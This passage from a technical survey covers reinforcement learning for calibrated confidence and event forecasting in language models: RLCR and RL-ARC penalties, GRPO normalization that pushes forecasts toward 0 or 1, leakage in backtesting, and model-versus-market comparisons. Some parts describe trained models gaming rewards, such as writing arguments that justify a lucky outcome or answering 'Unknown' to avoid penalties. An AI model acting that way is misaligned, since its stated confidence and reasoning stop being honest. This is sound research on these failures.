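RLCR rewards a model for being confident in a right answer, even if the model reached it through bad reasoning. Lee and Lee propose RL-ARC, in which the model also states its confidence that its reasoning is correct. RL-ARC adds two penalties to RLCR's reward. One penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the other penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

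On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised math accuracy from RLCR's 54.8% to 56.5%, close to RLVR's 56.9%, and lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16. On the Llama model, ECE on these tasks fell from 0.28 to 0.19, but math accuracy was still 2.8 points below RLVR's.

Training still grades only the final answer, so the method doesn't check whether the reasoning is right. The extra penalties also mean that the model scores best by understating its confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 0.1 and an answer had a 70% chance of being correct, the best-scoring answer confidence would be about 69% and the best-scoring reasoning confidence about 48%, so the reasoning confidence wouldn't be an estimate of any specific probability.

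Some of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks may come from a general tendency to understate confidence, which would help there because these models are overconfident. On Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC's AUROC on those tasks was 0.54, the same as RLCR's, so its confidence was lower but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Using only the penalty for wrong answers gave the lowest ECE, 0.15. On Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, which lowering every confidence uniformly couldn't have achieved.

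### Stating probabilities for several answers

A doctor with incomplete information may want a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. RLVR discourages such lists because it rewards a model for repeating its single best answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to produce them. The model reasons once and then gives three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier losses.

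Suppose the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and the reference list contains the first two. The Brier losses are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.31, so the reward is about 1.69. Several answers can count as correct because the reference is a list of plausible diagnoses.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases. They tested each list as a whole by combining its three confidences into a probability that at least one answer was right. The ECE of this probability was 0.02, compared with 0.13 when training rewarded only correct answers. The lists also contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model (0.77 per case against 0.65) and used fewer than half as many tokens. However, the first diagnosis in the list was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. In programming,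 the first solution in the list was right more often than the single-answer model's solution (48% against 27%).

Listing rival answers together should stop their confidences from adding up to more than 1, because the training format caps the total at 1 on questions with a single right answer. But on HotpotQA questions with one or both key paragraphs missing, the model nearly always made its three confidences add up to exactly 1, as though one of the answers had to be right, when the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 of a model trained to give one answer. A total of 0.3 would have scored far better under the Brier loss, but the model so rarely tried lower totals during training that it never learned to use them.

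## Learning from a single noisy outcome

A program that checks mathematics always gives the same answer the same mark, but a forecast's score depends on how a one-time event turns out. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has the lowest expected Brier loss, but its actual loss is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. There is therefore a 30% chance that training penalizes the best forecast more than a careless forecast of 10%, which would have lost only 0.01.

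The noise in these penalties averages out only over many questions. Suppose a model forecasts a series of events that each have a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting 90% instead of 70% raises the average penalty by 0.04, but on any single event it lowers the penalty by 0.08 if the event happens and raises it by 0.32 if it doesn't. It takes about 85 independent events for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. For an 80% forecast, it takes about 340.

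In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) measured the effect of this noise by training a small Qwen model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. The first rewarded the model for getting close to the answer. The second treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for getting close to the draw. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model trained on the true answers got about 75% right and the format-only model about 67.5%. The models trained on random draws averaged about 65%, so training on single outcomes was usually slightly worse than rewarding format alone.

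Noise alone could explain slow learning, but performance below the format-only model's suggests that something also pushed the forecasts in the wrong direction. Levy used standard GRPO, and in an October 2026 note he regrets keeping one of its steps, which he believes weakened his results from training on outcomes.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Standard GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division keeps the size of the updates steady from one question to the next.

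Take an event with a true chance of 0.7 and a group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Group average | −0.05 | −0.65 | −0.23 |
| Advantage of 0.9, before division | +0.04 | −0.16 | **−0.02** |
| Group standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
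| Advantage of 0.9, after division | +1 | −1 | **+0.4** |

Before the division, the 0.9 forecast has a negative expected advantage, so training discourages it, as it should under a proper score. After the division, its expected advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training reinforces the overconfident forecast.

The Brier reward favours honesty because the 0.9 forecast often gains a little but occasionally loses a lot. The division removes that difference in size. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that when a group contains only two distinct reward values, the gap between them has no effect on the advantages. Only which forecast was nearer to the outcome matters, and here the higher one is nearer 70% of the time. With groups of two, the Brier reward therefore creates the same incentive to exaggerate as absolute error.

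Larger groups preserve more information but still distort the target. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with many forecasts per question, the division has the same effect on training as changing the outcomes' chances. Each outcome's effective chance is proportional to its true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. A tiny constant is added to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero.

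For the Brier reward, this has a simple consequence. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster closely around a value *m*. When the event happens, the reward is −(1 − *q*)², which changes with *q* at a rate of 2(1 − *q*), so the rewards have a standard deviation proportional to 1 − *m*. When the event doesn't happen, the reward is −*q*² and the standard deviation is proportional to *m*. The division therefore makes training aim for a forecast with odds of

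*p*/(1 − *p*) × *m*/(1 − *m*),

the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already states.

If the true chance is 0.7 and the forecasts cluster around 0.5, the target is 0.7, which is correct. But once the forecasts reach 0.7, the target becomes 0.84, and once they reach 0.84, it becomes 0.93. The forecasts therefore pass the correct value and continue toward 1. If the true chance is below one half, they end up near 0 in the same way.

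Choosing another smooth proper score wouldn't help. For an honest report to be best, a slightly higher report must gain as much on average when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. Under any such score, this fixes the ratio between the score's slopes in the two cases at (1 − *q*)/*q*, and that ratio produces the distortion.

The division is much less harmful in mathematics, where a given output always gets the same reward. There it mostly changes how much weight each question has. In forecasting, the division also gives trivial differences full weight, so forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71 get advantages of +1 and −1, just as 0.1 and 0.9 do. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that updates become noisier under this kind of normalization as the rewards for a question get closer together.

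The same problem can arise when a model states confidence in its own answers. If every output in a group gives the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as forecasts of one event share one outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's faithful calibration scores by 0.06 on average.

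### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested the effect on a simple forecaster. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, they used a table that held, for each category, an adjustable probability of choosing each forecast from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it with the log score, using GRPO with and without the division, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). PPO subtracts a critic's estimate of the reward, while RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group.

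Standard GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 in every category whose true rate was above one half and to 0.01 in every category whose true rate was below it. The other three methods produced forecasts close to the true rates.

The second test used data from real biology experiments. Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. The researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes" and tested the model on genes that were not altered in any training example.

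| Algorithm | Simulated ECE | Simulated AUROC | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC | Gene accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Here AUROC compares "yes" cases with "no" cases. Accuracy barely differs because it depends only on whether each forecast falls on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the damage.

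The standard GRPO model's score on validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late point as the others to see the effect of continued training. Stopping training at the best validation score would presumably have limited the harm. They trained models only with the log score. For the Brier reward, they calculated the advantages and found a similar bias toward overconfident forecasts.

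Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the division by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open 106-billion-parameter model, on questions about real events. They used the Brier reward and the log score, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made the Brier and log scores progressively worse, while the model picked the right outcome about as often. Most of the decline came from worse calibration. Under their formula, the division can flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes when there are more than two, but in these runs it made the forecasts too extreme.

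### Forecasting the news with a 14-billion-parameter model

The same problem arose on a messier task in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and scheduled close. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, received the question and news headlines from before that date. A second round of training added 100,000 questions that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. The test set contained 1,265 later Polymarket questions, screened for leaked information about the outcomes.

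The reinforcement learning runs used each training question only once, in chronological order. Repeating questions led to severe overfitting, because the model had already learned how the events turned out.

The study compared four algorithms: GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation, ReMax, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DPO learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs instead of sampling new ones during training. After training on the 10,000 original questions, ReMax had the lowest Brier loss (0.199) and ECE (0.067).

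With standard GRPO and no extra safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%, compared with 7.9% for GRPO without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model reasoned that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event, then gave a probability of exactly zero. A high share of extreme forecasts doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, because some questions call for them, such as whether London's highest temperature on a given day would be 37–38°F. A model that avoided low probabilities there would be too cautious.

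Without the division, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, broke off words or wrote gibberish. The researchers added guardrails that reduced the reward for non-English text, gibberish and missing explanations, limited the length of the text, and stopped training early if necessary. With these guardrails and the larger question set, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges and gibberish was less common, though some broken phrases remained. Because the researchers added the guardrails and the extra data at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

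Penalties like these don't change which probability is best to report, as long as they depend only on the surrounding text. Adding a reward for a good explanation is riskier, because a judge might score explanations higher when they sound certain.

The main results were:

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
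| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models in the table used the larger question set. The ReMax result was significantly better than o1's at the 5% level, but part of that advantage comes from combining seven forecasts, which averages out some random error. GRPO without the division was almost as good, though its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. The market was far more accurate than any model.

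Even so, the ReMax forecasts contained some information that the market price did not reflect. A simulation placed a one-share bet on every test question, with a cent per share for costs. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. On these, the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price strongly favored one outcome, betting against the market worked no better than chance.

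Later work has applied similar training to newer models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model outperformed one seven times its size. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model that learned to search for evidence scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier loss, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to mean much on 265 questions. The trained model had the lowest calibration error of those tested and cost about 5% as much to run as the frontier models.

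#### Which proper score to use

Even without the division, the choice of score still affects what a model learns from a limited number of outcomes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on 7,076 questions with each of five proper scores, keeping the other settings fixed. One of these, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Two others are beta scores. Beta(2,8) concentrates its penalties at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates them around 50%.

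| Training reward | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five scores have the same best report, but Beta(8,8) gave clearly worse calibration. A likely reason is that its reward hardly changes between 5% and 15%, for example, so training gets little information about which is better. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so accurate forecasts were often low. The log and Brier rewards produced almost equally accurate forecasts, and those from the log reward were slightly better calibrated. The main comparison used only one training run per score, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

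### Replacing the outcome with a past win rate

If similar events have happened many times, the trainer can replace the single outcome with the rate at which that outcome occurred among them. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) did this in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at any point in an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win.

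They first tried scoring each forecast against the game's result, but this made calibration worse. They give two reasons. The result is one random draw from the rate the model is supposed to estimate, so the reward favors forecasts that lean toward whichever team happened to win. Also, when the model reasoned in words before forecasting, training on the final probability made the reasoning incoherent.

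To reduce the noise, they estimated how often teams in a similar situation had won in past games and rewarded the model for matching that rate. Suppose teams in one situation won 70% of the time. If the reward is the negative squared distance from 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 always gets 0 and a forecast of 0.9 always gets −0.04. The better forecast now always gets the higher reward, so GRPO's division can't reverse their order.

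The rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate from 100 independent past games has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Plays from the same game share a result, so they add less information than the same number of independent plays would. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (2024) found in simulations that a model fitted to 4,101 games of correlated plays was only as accurate as one fitted to half as many independent outcomes. The model's confidence intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true win probability 90% of the time.

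A past rate also leaves out any factor that wasn't used to decide which past events were similar. If the quarterback has just been injured and the rate doesn't account for injuries, a model that lowers its forecast gets a worse reward, even though over many games it would score better against actual results. Using the past rate as the target makes learning easier but can teach the model to ignore relevant knowledge.

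Singh and colleagues' results fit this trade-off. When their model forecast directly, without reasoning, it was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training. But its Brier score only matched those of the frontier model and a simple table-based estimator. The market's score was slightly better, which the researchers attribute to live information about the game that the other forecasters didn't have.

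Market prices are another less noisy target, and they are available for events without close precedent. Levy trained small Qwen models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, rewarding them for matching the current price. Their average log score against those prices rose to between −0.42 and −0.31, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison favours the Qwen models, because only they were trained to predict Polymarket prices. A model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes. Xu et al. describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias.

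#### Keeping the reward away from the reasoning

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a model argues badly for a 90% forecast and the event happens, training reinforces the bad argument along with the forecast. A sound argument for a 70% forecast in the same group scores lower, so training may discourage it. Over many questions, the model can learn to write arguments that justify an outcome instead of weighing the evidence. Xu et al. also note this risk for rewards based on a single outcome.

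Singh and colleagues prevented this in two ways. They either had the model forecast without reasoning, or let it reason but used a gradient mask to apply the training signal only to the tokens after the reasoning. With the mask, the model's reasoning still led to its forecast, whereas with ordinary training it did not. This matters for honesty as well as accuracy, because readers can't use an explanation to check a forecast that doesn't follow from it.

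The mask's drawback is that the model gets no reward for learning to reason better. Ye and colleagues trained their model's searches and reasoning along with its forecasts, without the division, and its searches and reasoning both improved. When they gave the original model the articles that the trained one had found, its Brier loss fell from 0.702 to 0.686. The trained model reached 0.628 with the same articles, so most of the gain came from how it used evidence. Masking the reasoning makes the most sense when a forecast depends on a few known facts, as in a football game, and the least when the model has to find its own evidence.

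### What to check, and in what order

The cheapest tests come first, because more data won't fix an algorithm that is aiming for the wrong probability.

1. **Run the algorithm on invented events with known chances.** Bereket and Leskovec's table of 20 categories is enough, and it doesn't require a language model. If the forecasts for a 70% category end up at 99%, the problem is in the training method.

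2. **Remove the division by the standard deviation, then look for anything else that changes the target.** In their comparison of scores, Turtel and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it trades forecast quality against staying close to that model. Bereket and Leskovec kept a small penalty of this kind and still got good calibration, so it is less urgent.

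3. **Ask whether the model needs to reason or search before it forecasts.** If it doesn't, the trainer can apply a proper score directly to the model's probabilities, as *ConfTuner* does. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, recommend this when the correct labels are known, because it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise from sampling outputs. The noise in the outcomes remains.

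4. **Track the Brier loss, ECE and spread of forecasts on later events.** Forecasts that pile up at 0 and 1 point to the division. Forecasts that all converge on one number suggest that the model is learning too little from each outcome. When Levy trained models on resolved questions and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles, they ended up answering 50% every time, for a Brier loss of 0.25. A constant forecast at the base rate is a harder baseline to beat. For Turtel and colleagues' test set, where 28.5% of events happened, it would have had a loss of 0.204.

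5. **Read some of the reasoning throughout training.** If it becomes incoherent while the scores still look good, add guardrails or a gradient mask.

6. **If learning is still too slow, add independent events before changing the target.** Several forecasts of one event can teach a model how to respond to new evidence, but they all share the same lucky or unlucky outcome. Past rates suit events that recur in similar conditions, and market prices suit heavily traded questions. Either way, keep a test set of actual outcomes, because a model can match the substitute target very closely and still copy its errors.

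## Writing questions about future events and testing the trained forecasters

Training on real outcomes requires thousands of questions, and waiting for that many events to resolve would take months. Researchers avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking about events that happened after the model's training data ended, so the model still has to predict them.

A usable question needs a forecast date, evidence published before that date, and an unambiguous rule for deciding the answer. The test questions must also resolve after every event in the training set. Otherwise, a model that learned during training who won an election could use that knowledge to "predict" the winner of the earlier primary.

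### From a news article to a reward

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into the 52,183 training questions of the OpenForesight dataset. The answers are short free text, usually a name or a place. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. This happens less often with free-text answers because a lucky guess is rarely right.

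One example starts from a *Guardian* live blog of 17 July 2025, the day Ukraine's parliament voted on a new prime minister. A language model generated a question from the article about who would be prime minister after the vote, along with a line of background and the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko. It also named parliament's official announcement as the source that settles the question. A second model checked that the article clearly supported the answer and that the question was about the future. It then replaced any hints with vaguer wording, and a text search discarded questions that still contained the answer.

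A search over stored news articles finds the five most relevant passages published at least a month before the event, in this case by 17 June. The forecaster, Qwen3-8B, reads them, reasons, and writes one name and a probability. Another model checks whether the name matches the recorded answer. If the forecaster names Svyrydenko at 30%, RLCR's formula gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and any other name at 30% gets −0.09. Chandak and colleagues add 1 for a correct answer, so the rewards become 1.51 and −0.09.

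The first model wrote 744,963 questions from 248,321 articles, and the second rejected 60% of them, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. More than 40% of the questions it selected still contained the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

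### Encouraging guesses on hard questions

The extra reward for correct answers solves a problem that RLCR's formula has on questions nobody can answer reliably. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with only that formula, which they call the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

An answer with a chance *p* of being right and a stated confidence *q* has an expected reward of *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which equals *q*(2*p* − *q*). Writing "Unknown" at 0% always gets 0, so a guess has a higher expected reward only if the model states less than twice the true chance. For example, if a guess has a 5% chance of being right, stating 5% has an expected reward of 0.0025. If the model overestimates the chance and states 15%, the expected reward falls to −0.0075.

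The extra 1 for a correct answer adds *p* to the expected reward. The honest 5% guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525, 21 times as much as before, and even the overconfident one has 0.0425. The best confidence to state is still *p*, because the bonus doesn't depend on *q*. With this reward, the model wrote "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. Its accuracy on the validation questions was higher than with RLCR's formula alone, and its Brier score was equally good. Rewarding accuracy alone gave a worse Brier score than stating 0% every time would have.

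### How facts from the future reach the model

Xu et al. distinguish feature leakage, in which the evidence contains later information, from parametric leakage, in which the model learned the outcome during pretraining. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues found examples of feature leakage in ordinary search engines. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

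Search rankings can leak information even when every page really is old. In a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology ranked prominently, though it became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A date filter can't catch this. OpenForesight's stored articles and one-month gap reduce the risk of feature leakage, but they also withhold the most recent evidence.

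Parametric leakage is harder to rule out because developers publish knowledge cutoffs as guidance for users, and models sometimes contain information about later events. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date of the model's weights as the safe limit. OpenForesight's test meets that standard because Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and the 302 test questions resolved between May and August.

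Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 chooses such questions, and one of them, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. The answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. Researchers can prevent this by keeping a question only if they could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.

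Questions written from news articles have a related bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 classifier on that dataset without giving it any evidence about the events, and it answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, against 25% by chance. Free-text answers remove the bias toward "yes", but the wording of a question can still reveal part of the outcome. For example, asking who parliament will confirm by 17 July implies that it will confirm somebody.

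### Writing the question before the outcome

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues avoid this bias by generating each question only from articles published before the forecast date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads newer articles and records what happened, without access to the forecasts. The researchers discard questions that it can't resolve with high confidence.

They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model made four forecasts for each question, and GRPO compared their log scores without dividing by the standard deviation. The two test sets had forecast dates from February 2025 onward and contained 500 generated questions and 293 questions written by people on Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

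| Forecaster | Metaculus Brier loss | Metaculus ECE | Generated Brier loss | Generated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | **0.179** | **0.104** | **0.198** | **0.060** |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The original model was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier loss of 0.25. Taking the median of several forecasts hardly helped, so the improvement didn't come from averaging out random variation. The gain on Metaculus is more convincing because those questions came from a different source than the training data.

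Some of the earliest test outcomes could have been in Qwen3's pretraining data. Turtel and colleagues say that the events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and its developers released the weights in April 2025, after the test period had begun. The original model's poor scores suggest that it couldn't easily recall those outcomes.

The resolving model can also record wrong outcomes, which is especially concerning with a log reward. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for automated resolution in an earlier project. They show that if 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster that knows those probabilities can improve its log score by never stating a probability below 3.8% or above 96.2%.

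### When a bold gamble looks like skill

A large test can contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. In ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Of the 914 from Polymarket, 468 were about sport. A model could do well on either group by learning a few habits that don't help with other subjects.

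Questions on different subjects can also depend on the same event. Forecasts made in September 2024 about American policy in 2025, for example, all depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hidden coin toss. Each of many later events has a 2/3 chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. Before the toss, the honest forecast for every event is 50%, which gets an average log score of −0.69 either way. A forecaster who assumes heads and always states 2/3 averages −0.64 if the coin lands heads and −0.87 if it lands tails.

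The gambler does worse on average, at −0.75, but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If the competition includes a second gambler who assumes tails, one of the two will almost certainly come first. When researchers compare many models and publicise the winner, that model may have won through a lucky guess about one event. More questions from the same months wouldn't fix this. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different forecast dates, so that a single election or pandemic can't determine the results of them all.

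The same problem can arise in training. If most training questions depend on one election, the rewards favour a model that was sure of the actual winner, even if the race was close.

### Learning to search for evidence

In the two systems above, the researchers choose the evidence and the model only interprets it. *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026) also trains the model to search for evidence. The model, an open Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, can make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data before it submits a probability. A filter blocks betting sites, removes pages with later dates, and uses Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to check each remaining result for leaks.

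The 2,113 training questions and 265 test questions come from Polymarket, and all the test questions resolved after the training questions. The researchers kept only questions whose market price was between 10% and 90% at the forecast date. The reward was 1 minus the Brier loss, or 0.55 if the model submitted nothing. A model can always get 0.75 by stating 50%, so submitting nothing is never its best option.

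Training reduced ECE by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128, and by 34% and 39% in two variants of the setup. The model submitted forecasts on 79% of questions before training and nearly 100% afterward, so the figures before and after training cover slightly different sets of questions. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question because the trained model was less likely to search again after an empty result.

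The exact resolution rule can greatly affect a forecast, as it did for a question about whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model began with a low estimate, then raised it to 75% after finding an April article about negotiations. It then took into account that the rules required Trump to attend in person, while the talks were going through intermediaries, and submitted 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 submitted 35%, the market price was 11%, and no such meeting took place.

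The paper presents the trained model as ahead of every frontier model it tested. The scores give a less flattering picture:

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions with prices of 30–70% |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

The trained model and Opus were nearly tied, and both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier loss of 0.25. Their forecasts must therefore have been too extreme, because moving every forecast halfway toward 50% lowers any Brier loss above 0.25. These questions were unusually hard because the researchers had removed those on which the market was nearly certain, so the scores aren't comparable with the 0.179 from *Future-as-Label*. Still, the result is better evidence that training made a cheap model competitive with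 an expensive one than that either model forecasts well without seeing the market price.

### Whether the calibration carries over

Calibration learned from forecasting seems to carry over to ordinary questions. Chandak and colleagues tested their model without news articles on SimpleQA and on two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and its calibration improved on all three. This is encouraging because forecasting questions are easy to produce in bulk and don't need human graders. As with RL-ARC, however, some of the improvement may come from lower confidence overall.

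Forecasting skill transfers less reliably between types of question. Training only on free-text questions didn't improve Qwen3-8B's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 of those to the final training set. In a small live tournament described in *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*, an OpenAI model trained on forecasting scored higher than its baseline on numerical questions (an average of 14.6 against 9.3) but lower on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 against 2.4).

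Training can also make forecasts more consistent in some ways and less consistent in others. *OpenForecaster*, a summary by Chandak's group, reports seven consistency checks on their model's long-range forecasts, each measuring the profit a trader could guarantee from inconsistent forecasts. After training, that profit fell on six checks but rose by 46% on the one that compares a claim with its negation.

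### Comparisons with markets and frontier models

Trained open models now come close to some much larger general models, but they still trail the market. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported results for GLM-4.5-Air, which they had trained to search and forecast at several dates before each event resolved. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training reduced its Brier loss, summed over all possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same tools, had a loss of 0.624. The trained model's average log score was 0.40 below the market's, and Sonnet's was 0.36 below.

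Ye and colleagues also trained the same base model with Chandak's method. The resulting model did better than the untrained model on one benchmark but worse on the other, where its Brier loss was 0.765. It searched and read less than the untrained model, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4, probably because it had learned to forecast from passages already selected for it.

Most of the strongest live systems instead combine general frontier models with better data, search tools and several forecasts per question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of evidence up to May, casts doubt on claims from backtests that AI has matched the best human forecasters. It found that most outcome-trained open models had come close to an earlier generation of commercial models but hadn't matched the best ones available at the time. Some live evidence does favour these open models. The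 model from *Future-as-Label* reached first place in the sports section of ProphetArena, a live forecasting benchmark.

In the newest comparison with people, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935), according to Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The professionals' lead over the bots had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In a separate tournament, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

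These results show how well AI systems can forecast, but they don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. It also warns that success on ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier.

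### Whether more training would keep helping

The case for scaling up is that labels are nearly unlimited. Every day's news settles thousands of questions, which can already be written and resolved automatically. When Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on larger and larger parts of OpenForesight, its accuracy and Brier score kept improving, and the model eventually matched or beat much larger ones. Each event can also provide several training examples. Ye and colleagues found that forecasting the same 1,028 events at several dates instead of one lowered the Brier loss from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gains on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

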